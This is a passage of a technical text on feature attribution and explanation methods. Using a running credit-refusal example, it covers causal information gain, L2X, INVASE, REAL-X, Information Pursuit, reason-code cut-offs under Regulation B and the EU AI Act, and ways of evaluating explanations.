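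Sudjianto and Burakov found something similar in their simulation. When they removed instalment debt from the formula that determined defaults, it kept most of its order-averaged evidence. Instalment debt still rose with the financial stress that also produced late payments and heavy card use, so it still indicated a higher risk of default even though it no longer contributed to that risk.

Conditioning on the features the model reads solves part of the problem. Once we know about the account and the missed payment, distance adds nothing and scores zero. But if distance matched account-holding exactly, the same calculation would also give the account zero, because we could infer account-holding from distance. Vergara and Estévez criticize the strictest definition of relevance for this reason. It requires a feature to provide information that all the others together lack, so it discards both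 features when they are copies of each other.

Information gain can also miss a feature the model uses. For example, a lender might see an applicant's total bank deposits, which combine salary with transfers from relatives, and also see the transfers separately. A model that bases its decision on salary would subtract the transfers from the total. If the transfers are independent of salary, they provide no information on their own about the model's output, even though the model needs them to calculate every applicant's salary.

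Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that many popular attribution methods give suppressors importance, and treats this as a defect because a suppressor has no association with the outcome. It would be a defect if the goal were to find predictors of default. But if the applicant asks what the model used, it is correct to give the suppressor importance, and its information gain of zero is misleading.

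### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, respond to the problem of association by replacing observation with intervention. Instead of asking how uncertain Y is among cases where X happens to equal x, they ask how uncertain it would be if somebody set X to x. *Causal entropy* is the average of this uncertainty over the values somebody might set, and *causal information gain* is the resulting fall:

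I_c = H(Y) − Σ p′(x) H(Y | do(X = x))

Here p′ is the *intervention protocol*, which states how often each value will be set.

In one example, an ice-cream shop's sales depend on the temperature and on advertising. Temperature also affects how many people wear shorts. Ordinary information gain about sales is 0.56 bits for shorts and 0.41 for advertising, so an owner who followed it would try to increase sales by getting more people to wear shorts. Causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 for advertising.

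The calculation requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises from its causes and from chance. If we are asking what the lender's program used, we already have this model, because the program determines how the entries produce the decision. Changing the distance entry never changes the output, so its causal information gain is zero. Janzing and colleagues used the same kind of intervention to defend interventional attributions.

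The protocol is harder to justify and, like the reference in an attribution, can determine which feature comes first. Under Rule 1, if we enter missed payments and missing accounts as often as they really occur, the gains are 0.330 bits for the missed payment and 0.027 for the missing account, as before. If we instead set each fact to true half of the time, the missed payment falls to 0.041 bits and the missing account rises to 0.168, which reverses the ranking. Equal weighting has a precedent, since the philosophers of science who first proposed the idea used it.

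If we always enter a missed payment, the gain is −0.320 bits. The lender normally accepts almost everyone under Rule 1, so giving every applicant a missed payment makes the decisions less predictable. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) proves that causal information gain can be negative, unlike ordinary information gain.

A feature can affect the decision even when the measure is zero. A 30% chance of refusal and a 70% chance have the same entropy, so an intervention that moved every applicant from one to the other would leave the uncertainty unchanged. Simoes and colleagues defend the measure by noting that comparing averages can also miss an effect, because an intervention can make an outcome much more predictable without changing its average. This defence is weak for a refused applicant, who cares about the direction of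 the change.

Explaining why borrowers default, rather than why the model made its decision, would require a causal model of borrowers, which lenders seldom have. The 2023 definitions also cover only variables with a finite number of values, so using them would mean dividing income into bands. Simoes and colleagues left the design of practical estimators to future work.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to supply the missing model for attributions by inferring a causal graph from the data and estimating the strength of its links. It reports better insertion scores than other methods, meaning that adding its top-ranked features first does more to recover the right predictions. On one of its medical datasets, however, the method scored 0.8594 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.8589 for a version of SHAP that uses no causal graph. Even a clear lead would not have shown that the graph was right,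 because insertion scores measure prediction, and a feature can predict an outcome without causing it, as the number of people wearing shorts predicts ice-cream sales.

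## Selecting features by information gain

Information gain can score a set of features as well as a single one. If an explanation may name k features, the best set is the one whose values, taken together, reduce uncertainty about the decision most:

S* = argmax I(X_S; Y), over all sets S of k features

X_S stands for the values of the features in the set S, and Y for the decision. Scoring whole sets avoids filling the explanation with near copies of the top feature, but there are too many sets to try. A model with 100 features has over 17 trillion sets of ten. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2016), in *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection*, note that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that every known method that solves all cases uses a search that can grow exponentially. Each score is also hard to estimate, because ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024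 ways and many of them will be rare or missing in the data.

### Greedy selection

Most methods therefore add one feature at a time. They start with the feature that has the highest information gain, then add whichever feature raises the total most. Because

I(X_S, X_i; Y) = I(X_S; Y) + I(X_i; Y | X_S)

the next feature is always the one with the highest gain given those already in the set. A copy of a selected feature adds nothing, so this rule passes over it.

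The rule fails when features are informative only together. In Vergara and Estévez's example, the outcome is "yes" if x₁ is true or if exactly one of x₂ and x₃ is true. A greedy method, which looks only one step ahead, picks x₁ first, lowering the uncertainty from 0.811 bits to 0.5. It then stops because neither x₂ nor x₃ adds information alone, although the two together would determine the outcome.

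Many published methods also simplify their estimates of the gains by assuming that the selected features are independent of one another, both given the candidate feature and given the candidate and the outcome together. Gao and colleagues show that both assumptions can hold only if the data have a very specific structure, in which the candidate is more informative than all the selected features together, so the method should have picked it first.

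Even a perfect search would return one set for the whole population, whereas a local explanation needs a selection that varies with the applicant.

### L2X

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a neural network to make that selection. Their method, L2X, explains a model that already exists. The user sets k and supplies a collection of inputs with the model's output for each. L2X then works as follows:

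1. A network called the selector reads the complete input and gives every feature an importance score.
2. The method draws k features at random, favouring those with high scores, and sets the others to zero.
3. A second network, the predictor, reads this reduced input and predicts the original model's output.
4. Training adjusts both networks together to improve the predictions.

The aim is still to maximise I(X_S; Y), except that S now depends on the input. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal selector would choose, for each input x, the k features that maximise

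E[ log P(Y | x_S) | x ]

with the average taken over the outputs the model might give for x. When the decision follows a fixed rule, the best features are simply those that make the actual decision most probable, so the selector ranks sets by pointwise information. With k = 1, it would pick our applicant's missed payment under Rule 1, while her two facts would tie under Rule 2.

Nobody can calculate P(Y | x_S) directly for a large model. It would mean averaging the model's output over every input that shares the selected values, for every possible set. L2X replaces it with the predictor's estimate Q, using the inequality

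E[ log Q(Y | X_S) ] ≤ E[ log P(Y | X_S) ]

The two sides are equal only when Q matches P. The left side is called a variational lower bound, and raising it raises the minimum information that the selected features are guaranteed to contain.

Selection itself causes another difficulty. Neural networks learn by following gradients, and a feature that is either in or out provides none. During training, L2X therefore replaces each all-or-nothing draw with weights between 0 and 1:

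Cᵢ = exp[(log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ]

Here pᵢ is the probability of drawing feature i, Gᵢ is random noise, and τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, such as the 0.1 Chen and colleagues used, one feature usually gets nearly all the weight. L2X makes k of these draws, keeps each feature's largest weight, and multiplies the input by the result. After training, it drops the noise and reports the k features with the highest scores. Explaining a new case takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP need thousands of model runs.

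The 2018 tests used models that are small by today's standards. They included four artificial data sets whose relevant features were known. L2X did better than LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods on two of them. It was among the best on the other two, including one where two features were informative only as a pair. L2X can find such pairs because it chooses the k features jointly.

Chen and colleagues also used L2X to explain a network that classified the sentiment of film reviews with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X selected ten words from each. Given only those ten words, the network made the same prediction as before for over 90% of reviews. Human raters saw the ten words for each of 500 reviews and guessed the sentiment. Their guesses matched the network's prediction 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people reading whole reviews, a figure Chen and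 colleagues cite from another paper.

Surprisingly, raters did as well with ten words as with the full review. The difference of one percentage point may be chance, but training a selector to reproduce a verdict also rewards it for leaving out words that suggest the opposite verdict. The raters' success shows that the selected words convey the verdict, but not that the network relied on them.

A fixed k is awkward because some decisions need more features than others. INVASE, a 2019 method from Jinsung Yoon's group, gives each feature its own probability of selection and charges a penalty for every feature selected. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the quantity it maximises, leaving out a term that only steadies training, as

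E[ log Q(Y | x_S) − λ|S| ]

The user sets λ, the price of a feature, and the number of features then varies from case to case.

### When the selection gives away the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and allowed it to select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, although one pixel's value can't contain that much information about a digit. This happened through what researchers call *encoding*. The selector, which receives the whole image, had learned to recognise the digit and indicate it by the position of the pixel it selected, and the predictor had learned to infer the digit from that position.

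The card example shows how badly encoding can distort an explanation. Suppose we train INVASE on Rule 2, which refuses 82% of applicants. To select the fewest facts on average while keeping its predictions accurate, it would select nothing for a refusal and one fact for an acceptance. The predictor would be right every time, but our applicant would receive an explanation containing no facts. Under Rule 1, where acceptances are more common, it would instead select nothing for an acceptance and one fact for a refusal. Either fact would work, so the method might tell her only about the missing account.

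Better training would not prevent this. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the outcome and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to INVASE's problem never selects more than one feature. *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of cases, the selector and predictor with the best training score exploit the pattern of hidden features.

These methods can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. For a patient with chest pain, a chest X-ray may be the most useful evidence when the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is normal, while heart imaging is more useful when the level is abnormal. The selector can use the troponin level to choose the appropriate scan without selecting troponin itself. In artificial data with such a feature, INVASE selected it in 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%, although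 it mattered in every case.

### Attempts to prevent encoding

Jethani and colleagues address this by training the predictor separately, on inputs with features hidden at random. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information about the outcome, so the predictor can't learn to use the pattern as a code. EVAL-X uses such a predictor to test the selections of other methods, and REAL-X uses one to train a new selector.

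When EVAL-X classified digits from the single pixels L2X had selected, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy was 50.3% with INVASE's selections and 86.7% with REAL-X's. In the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the feature that determined which others mattered, but it also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. Two radiologists then ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method 2.29. This is strong evidence that REAL-X's selections make medical sense, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used those regions.

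EVAL-X does not catch every explanation that encodes the model's verdict. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations by looking up the verdict and listing words from the text that usually go with it. These lists ignored how the model reached its verdict, but EVAL-X failed to flag lists of 10 to 100 tokens. Hiding features at random during training doesn't help here, because the listed words themselves are evidence of the verdict. Such a list would probably also have done well with the raters in the L2X study.

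Methods other than trained selectors are also at risk. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show that methods which explain one chosen class, including LIME and SHAP, can make that class look more likely than it is. Their alternative favours features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to those the model gives for the complete input.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding as a conditional dependence in which the choice of features gives information about the outcome beyond what the selected values give. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) uses a similar idea and shows that, to avoid the problem, a method must make the probability of selecting a set depend only on the values in that set, not on the outcome or the values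 left out.

Even the ideal L2X selector violates this condition. With k = 1 under Rule 1, it shows the missed payment if the applicant has no account. If she has an account, it shows the account, because having one makes acceptance certain. Anyone who knows this can infer from a displayed missed payment that the applicant has no account and that the lender refused her, although a missed payment alone gives refusal a probability of only 0.8. REAL-X would make the same selections if we limited it to one feature, and Oosterhuis and colleagues consider REAL-X an improvement that doesn't solve the underlying problem.

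The remaining leak does little harm to an applicant who reads "missed payment" and takes it at face value. It is more serious for researchers who judge explanations by how well people can predict the decision from them, because part of the predictive success comes from facts that the explanation does not state.

Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, SUWR, meets the condition by revealing features in rounds. It begins with every feature hidden. In each round it uses only the values already visible to decide whether to stop and, if not, what to reveal next, and it can't hide a feature again. A hidden value therefore never influences the selection. This makes the method somewhat less flexible, because the first round has to treat every applicant alike.

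### Information Pursuit

An older method also selects features in sequence. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced Information Pursuit in 1996 for tracking roads in satellite images. Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, use it to build classifiers that explain their own predictions. The user writes a list of questions about the input, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. The method asks the question with the highest information gain about the outcome, notes the answer, and recalculates:

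next question = argmax I(q(X); Y | answers so far)

It stops when one outcome is almost certain or when no remaining question is informative. The questions and answers are the explanation.

Information Pursuit chooses each question using the applicant's answers so far, so its later questions differ from one applicant to the next, whereas greedy selection for a population averages over all the answers people might give. Under Rule 1, the missed payment has the higher gain, so the method checks it first. Our applicant missed one, and the decision remains uncertain until the method checks whether she has an account. Under Rule 2, the method checks the account first. She has none, so her refusal is certain and the method stops.

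| Applicant | Share | Questions under Rule 1 | Questions under Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, no account | 8% | payment, account: decline | account: decline |
| Missed payment, has an account | 2% | payment, account: accept | account, payment: decline |
| No missed payment, no account | 72% | payment: accept | account: decline |
| No missed payment, has an account | 18% | payment: accept | account, payment: accept |

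Settling the decision takes an average of 1.1 questions under Rule 1 and 1.2 under Rule 2. Asking the questions in the opposite order would raise these averages to 1.8 and 1.9.

Our applicant's explanation now depends on the rule, and under both rules it is a sufficient set. Selecting by information gain doesn't always give the smallest such set. Under Rule 2, the explanation for an applicant with an account and a missed payment includes both, although the missed payment alone guarantees refusal. The account comes first because it is the most informative feature to ask about first across all applicants, even though it counts against refusing this one.

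Finding the questioning strategy with the lowest average number of questions is NP-complete, so Information Pursuit also looks only one step ahead. If the user allowed every possible yes-or-no question and the input fully determined the outcome, Information Pursuit would need at most one more question on average than the best strategy. Nobody has proved how close it comes to the best strategy with the limited lists of questions that people actually write. Chattopadhyay and colleagues partly guard against missing features that are informative only together by stopping only if the remaining questions stay uninformative for several more steps. In the example with x₁, x₂ and x₃, if x₁ is false and the method goes on to ask about x₂, the question about x₃ then provides a full bit of information.

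### Learning which question to ask

The gains get harder to calculate as answers accumulate, because soon hardly any training cases match all of them. The 2022 version trains a model of how the answers and outcomes vary together, then draws samples from it to estimate each gain. For images of digits, with questions about small patches of pixels, this took about 47 seconds per question.

In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) avoid the calculation by training two networks. The querier takes the answers so far and selects the next question. The classifier takes the same answers plus the new one and predicts the outcome. Training minimises the difference between this prediction and the one the complete input would support, first with random sets of answered questions and then with sequences the querier produces. They prove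 that the best possible querier selects the question with the highest information gain, as the original method does. With this method, choosing a question about a digit took 0.11 seconds.

L2X also trains two networks together. Its selector can pass on a code in its choice of features, but the querier cannot, because it sees only the parts of the input it has already queried.

The faster version performed about as well as the slower one on simple tasks and better on some harder ones. On artificial patient records covering 200 diseases, it identified the right disease in 68.1% of cases after 20 questions about symptoms, compared with 55.6% for an earlier method that models the answers jointly. The earlier method did slightly better on two data sets with only about 500 training patients.

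### A new predictor or an existing model

Information Pursuit and L2X both select a short list of features for their information about an outcome. In Information Pursuit, the classifier receives only the answers to the selected queries, so the list contains everything it used about the case. L2X is meant to explain a model that received the whole input, and nothing in its design guarantees that the selected features are the ones the model relied on.

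A lender could not get the stronger guarantee by running Information Pursuit alongside its present model. Suppose the applicants who live far from a branch are exactly those who have no account, and the list of questions includes both facts. A new predictor trained to imitate Rule 2 might use only the question about distance. Distance would then correctly explain the new predictor's answer but not the lender's decision, because Rule 2 doesn't use distance. To benefit from the guarantee, the lender would have to make its decisions with the new predictor and accept whatever accuracy it has.

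### An application to radiology reports

In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured that drawback on written reports of chest X-rays. They extracted more than 590,000 factual statements from over 220,000 reports, grouped similar ones, and kept 520 as questions, such as whether a report mentions a moderate-sized hiatal hernia. A language model, Flan-T5-large, answers each question "yes", "no" or "unknown" from the report's text. A querier and a classifier like those from 2023 then predict whether the patient has a particular condition, stopping at 85% confidence or after 200 questions.

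They tested six findings on 39,613 reports and measured average precision, which is 1 when a system ranks every report with the finding above every report without it. The table compares their system with two others. A concept bottleneck model also predicts from interpretable facts, but it combines all of them in a linear formula. CXR-BERT, a radiology language model that they trained further on each task, gives no explanation.

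| Finding | IP-CRR | Concept bottleneck | CXR-BERT, all layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Calcification of the aorta | 0.578 | 0.345 | 0.992 |
| Support devices | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.964 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.962 |
| Pneumonia | 0.468 | 0.432 | 0.641 |

On every finding, IP-CRR did better than the other interpretable system but worse than CXR-BERT. The gap with CXR-BERT is small enough for lung opacity that a hospital might accept it in return for the explanation, but it is very large for calcification of the aorta. Ge and colleagues attribute the differences largely to CXR-BERT's more complex network, but a gap that large may also mean that the 520 questions miss information in the reports needed to identify that finding.

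The explanations are also much longer than those for the card. For lung opacity, the system reached an average precision of nearly 0.95 after 30 questions and 0.97 after 100. For most findings, it needed fewer than 150 questions to reach 95% confidence. That is a small part of the list, but far more than a doctor would want to read for each patient.

The guarantee also covers only the step from answers to diagnosis. If Flan-T5 wrongly answers "no" to a question about the report, the chain of questions will still show exactly what the classifier received, but the doctor will get false information about the report.

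## Cutting the scores to a short list and testing it

A refusal letter has room for only a few reasons. A lender that scores every entry in a credit file needs a rule for choosing which entries to give as reasons, and a way to check the resulting list.

### Cut-off rules

The card model has too few features to show how the rules differ. Suppose instead that a lender refuses a loan and an attribution method produces the eight scores below. Positive scores count towards the refusal and negative ones against it. The absolute values of all eight add up to 100.

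| Feature | Score | Three highest | 80% of the total | Penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 30 | listed | listed | listed |
| Card balance | 16 | listed | listed | listed |
| Share of card limit in use | 14 | listed | listed | |
| Recent credit applications | 12 | | listed | |
| Card limit | 10 | | listed | |
| Loan amount | 9 | | | |
| Length of credit history | 5 | | | |
| Income | −4 | | | |

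The simplest rule reports the k highest scores. LIME and L2X both work this way and leave k to the user. A second rule, which Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) use in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, adds features in order of size until they make up a chosen share of the total. Four features reach 72% here and five reach 82%, so a threshold of 80% gives five reasons. A third rule charges a price λ for each feature and chooses the set S that maximises

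Σ |scoreᵢ| − λ|S|, summed over the features in S

With λ = 15, only the two features that score more than 15 are worth including. INVASE uses the same kind of penalty but weighs it against predictive accuracy instead of a sum of scores.

Always giving a fixed number of reasons means ignoring how large the scores are. When Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant with the late payment is compared with random near-passers, delinquency contributes 1.87 to the gap in her score and the length of her credit history contributes 0.40. Everything else counted in her favour, so a lender that always gave four reasons would have to include two that had helped her.

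Even the second reason, her long credit history, would puzzle her. Her oldest account was over 24 years old, while the comparison group's averaged under seven. Her long history counted against her because the simulation's designers had made a short history lower the risk of people who use much of their card limit. An 80% rule would leave this reason out if only positive contributions count towards the total, because delinquency alone then passes 80%. It would include the reason if negative contributions also count, by their size.

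### Grouping related features

Three of the eight features in the table describe the same card. If we add their scores, card borrowing has a total of 40 and replaces the late payment as the leading reason. The three-reason list then becomes card borrowing, late payment and recent applications. Splitting one characteristic into several entries can therefore push it down the list, or fill the list with versions of the same reason.

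Adding the scores is only a shortcut, because the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have all three of certain facts in their file, and the reference person has none of them. Each fact gets one third of the credit for a refusal. If we treat two of the facts as one group, there are two items to reveal instead of three, and the group gets one half of the credit instead of two thirds. A lender that wants to report groups should calculate the scores for the groups directly.

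A group's score also doesn't show which of its fields to name. In the second comparison, with similar near-passers, revolving credit ranked first for Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant. That could mean a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. Her limit was close to the near-passers' average of $29,493, but her balance was about twice theirs, which points to heavy use.

### Reasons the law requires

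In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. Telling an applicant that her score was too low is not specific enough. The lender must either send the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. Neither card rule uses distance from a branch, so a lender using either one couldn't cite distance as a reason, however well it predicted the refusal.

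The official commentary on the regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but it says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets lenders compare the applicant either with applicants who just passed or with all applicants, and this choice can change which reasons are given.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act is less specific. It applies to certain decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, and that significantly affect a person. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision. The Act takes effect in stages, with its duties for high-risk systems among the last.

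"Principal reasons" and "main elements" both require a selection, but neither phrase specifies whether the lender in the table should give two, three or five reasons.

### Stability over repeated runs

LIME draws random samples, so running it twice on the same case can give two different lists. Conti and colleagues measure this by running a method many times on one case and turning each run's scores into a list. They also make a list from the average scores, then calculate the weight of evidence for that list:

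log [ p / (1 − p) ] − log [ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ]

Here p is the share of runs that produce exactly the same list, and p₀ is the list's prior probability, 1/2ᵐ for a list of m features. If 40 of 50 runs agree on a list of three, the weight is log 28, or 3.33. The same agreement on a list of five gives 4.82.

These intermediate values are hard to interpret because the prior p₀ is the chance that a random selection includes the m features, with or without others, whereas p counts only exact matches. The extremes are clearer, since the weight is +∞ when every run gives the list and −∞ when none does. Conti and colleagues tested the 80% rule on 50 cases from each of four datasets. The table shows how many cases got the same list in every run.

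| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Heart disease | 11 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Mobile phones | 0 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Customer churn | 5 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

For five of the mobile phone cases, none of LIME's runs produced the list made from its average scores. Conti and colleagues still call LIME and SHAP comparable because their finite weights have similar distributions. That comparison leaves out the cases where SHAP was perfectly stable, which include every case in two of the datasets.

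Some of the instability comes from the cut-off. In the invented list, the third feature scores 14 and the fourth 12, so a small fluctuation can swap them. Conti and colleagues prove that if the two scores vary independently, the higher one stays ahead with a probability of at least

1 − (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / (μᵢ − μⱼ)²

where μ is a score's mean and σ its standard deviation. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the order holds in at least 87.5% of runs. The 80% rule has a similar weak point, because the first five features pass the threshold by only two points. Conti and colleagues' proof for that rule has a flaw, however. It assumes that all the scores vary independently and always add up to 1, which is impossible unless they don't vary at all.

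Using more samples per LIME run also helps. When Conti and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 5,000 on the diabetes data, there were far fewer cases in which no run matched the average list.

A stable list can still be wrong, since a program that always printed "income" would be perfectly stable. Conti and colleagues used data on the *Titanic*'s passengers to check whether each method named sex and ticket class, which historians consider the main factors in survival. SHAP named exactly those two in every run for 23 of 50 passengers and in no run for the other 27. The results for those 27 don't prove that SHAP was wrong, because the model may have relied on age for some passengers.

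### Stability when the input or the model changes

Other tests change the input slightly and check whether the explanation stays the same. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation can fail these tests because of a fault in the model. When Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of at most 0.05 to an image's pixels, the classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong. At 0.06 it got 85% wrong, although the images still looked much the same. A faithful explanation should change when the model's decision changes, so they compare explanations only between similar inputs for which the model gives the same class and nearly the same output.

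Retraining a model can change which features it relies on. If a credit file contains two nearly identical measures of income, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that has to place one measure above the other will either change after retraining or be wrong for one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features overlap in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Reporting the two measures as one group avoids having to choose between them.

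### Agreement between methods

Many analysts check an explanation by running a second method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly explained models. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree.

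The interviews also established what analysts mean by disagreement. For 21 of them, the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, was the most critical information. Nineteen cared whether a feature counted for or against the outcome, and 18 about the order of the top features. All but one thought that the numbers themselves could not be compared across methods, because LIME reports slopes and SHAP reports shares of an output. The simplest of the six measures that Krishna and colleagues built from these answers is

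feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Two lists of three that share two features score 0.67. The score needs careful interpretation when there are few features, because even random lists can overlap a lot. In the invented example, two random lists of five drawn from the eight features would share about three on average, for a score of 0.63.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, including decision trees and neural networks. The methods often disagreed with each other across the types of model and data. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

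Two methods can disagree even when both are correct for what they measure, as LIME and Shapley values do for the card applicant under Rule 2. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that they are correct, because methods with similar designs can make the same mistake.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A more direct check is to remove the listed features and see what the model does. A deletion test replaces features with reference values one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from the reference and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly if the list is good. A related measure, which Kiourti and colleagues describe, takes many sets of features of the same size and calculates

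corr( Σ scoreᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S replaced) )

A high correlation means that removing a set with a high total score usually changes the output a lot.

All of these tests depend on the replacement values. Under Rule 1 with the fixed reference, replacing either of the card applicant's facts takes the output from 1 to 0, so a deletion test can't rank one above the other. If we average over the population instead, replacing the missed payment lowers the output to 0.1, while replacing the missing account lowers it only to 0.8. Methods that put the missed payment first, as Shapley values with the population reference do, now score better. A method's score therefore depends partly on whether it uses the same reference as the test.

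Like leave-one-out scoring, a deletion test misses duplicated reasons. Under Rule 2, removing the first fact changes nothing because the second still produces a refusal. An insertion test that starts from the fixed reference does detect them, because restoring either fact alone produces a refusal.

The most serious fault is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested explanations of answers about contracts by deleting the 100 highest-scoring words. Real contracts aren't missing those words, so some of the fall in the answer's probability could be the model's reaction to damaged text. Remove and Retrain addresses this by retraining the model without the top features. But the retrained model is not the one that made the decision, and Krishna and colleagues point out that people often have to explain models they can't access,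 which rules out retraining.

### Planted ground truth

Researchers can avoid unrealistic deletions by building artificial data in which removing a feature leaves an ordinary input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) does this for three kinds of data and tests nine methods.

They started from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with parts such as beaks, wings and tails. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not unusual input for the model. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted each outline into a series of up to 1,251 distances from the silhouette's centre. The third kind of data was a table with three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

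For each part or feature j, they define the true importance as

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without j)

"Without" means removing a part for the birds and lowering a feature by one step for the tabular data. The ground truth therefore reflects what the model does, even if the model has learned the wrong thing. Each explanation is scored on its similarity to this ground truth, with 1 being a perfect match. The table shows five of the methods, including RISE, which hides random parts of the input and averages the resulting outputs.

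| Method | Bird silhouettes | Outlines as series | Three-feature table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | |

No method did well on all the data it was tried on, and the methods' ranking also depended on the measure. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity of the six methods tested but was the best at separating relevant from irrelevant pixels. It scored 0.932 on that measure and the gradient scored 0.500, where guessing gives 0.5.

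The gradient's success on the table is weak evidence of its quality, because the planted truth is the output's response to a change of 0.01 in a feature, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP measured something different, since they compared each input with a reference of all zeros. KernelSHAP also used only 25 samples on silhouettes, while LIME used 1,500.

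Another limitation is that importance is defined by removing one feature at a time. Under Rule 2, both of the card applicant's facts would therefore have a true importance of zero, and a method that assigned importance to both would score lower.

Conti and colleagues instead generated data with three informative features and seven noisy combinations of them. They trained a model and checked whether LIME's top three features matched the informative ones or the ones the model ranked highest. With little noise in the combinations, LIME's choices matched the model's ranking much better than the informative features, because the model itself relied on the redundant combinations. Comparing LIME only with the informative features would have mistaken this reliance for an error in LIME. At moderate noise levels, LIME's choices matched the informative features better than they matched the model's ranking.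 Narrowing LIME's kernel brought the two results together, which suggests that LIME had been sampling too far from the case it was explaining.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attributions can be useless for predicting how a model will respond to a change. The theorem is about particular methods, models and questions, but people often cite it loosely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as saying that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

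The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, the method scores each feature as if its function were the whole model. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. The theorem doesn't cover the conditional form of the Shapley value, which isn't linear because it can credit a feature the model ignores. It also doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients.

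The model class must be flexible enough to combine the behaviours in question near the input with two-piece linear functions further away. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models don't. The feature must vary continuously, and the reference must include some values outside the neighbourhood of the input.

The question is which of two behaviours the model shows when one feature moves within a fixed distance of its present value. For instance, does the predicted risk rise or fall as income increases slightly? Someone who sees only the attribution has to decide. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest among models with the second. Then, for every way of reading the attribution,

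specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof shows that any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution. Suppose a model predicts default from income alone, and its predicted risk is 0.6 for an applicant and 0.4 on average for the population. Income must then receive an attribution of 0.2. But the predicted risk could be rising or falling at the applicant's income, as long as the average stays at 0.4. The card example shows the same problem with yes-or-no features. With the fixed reference, each fact scores 0.5 under both rules, although opening an account would reverse the refusal only under Rule 1.

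This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average for one family of simple curves. The attribution and the slope had opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these curves.

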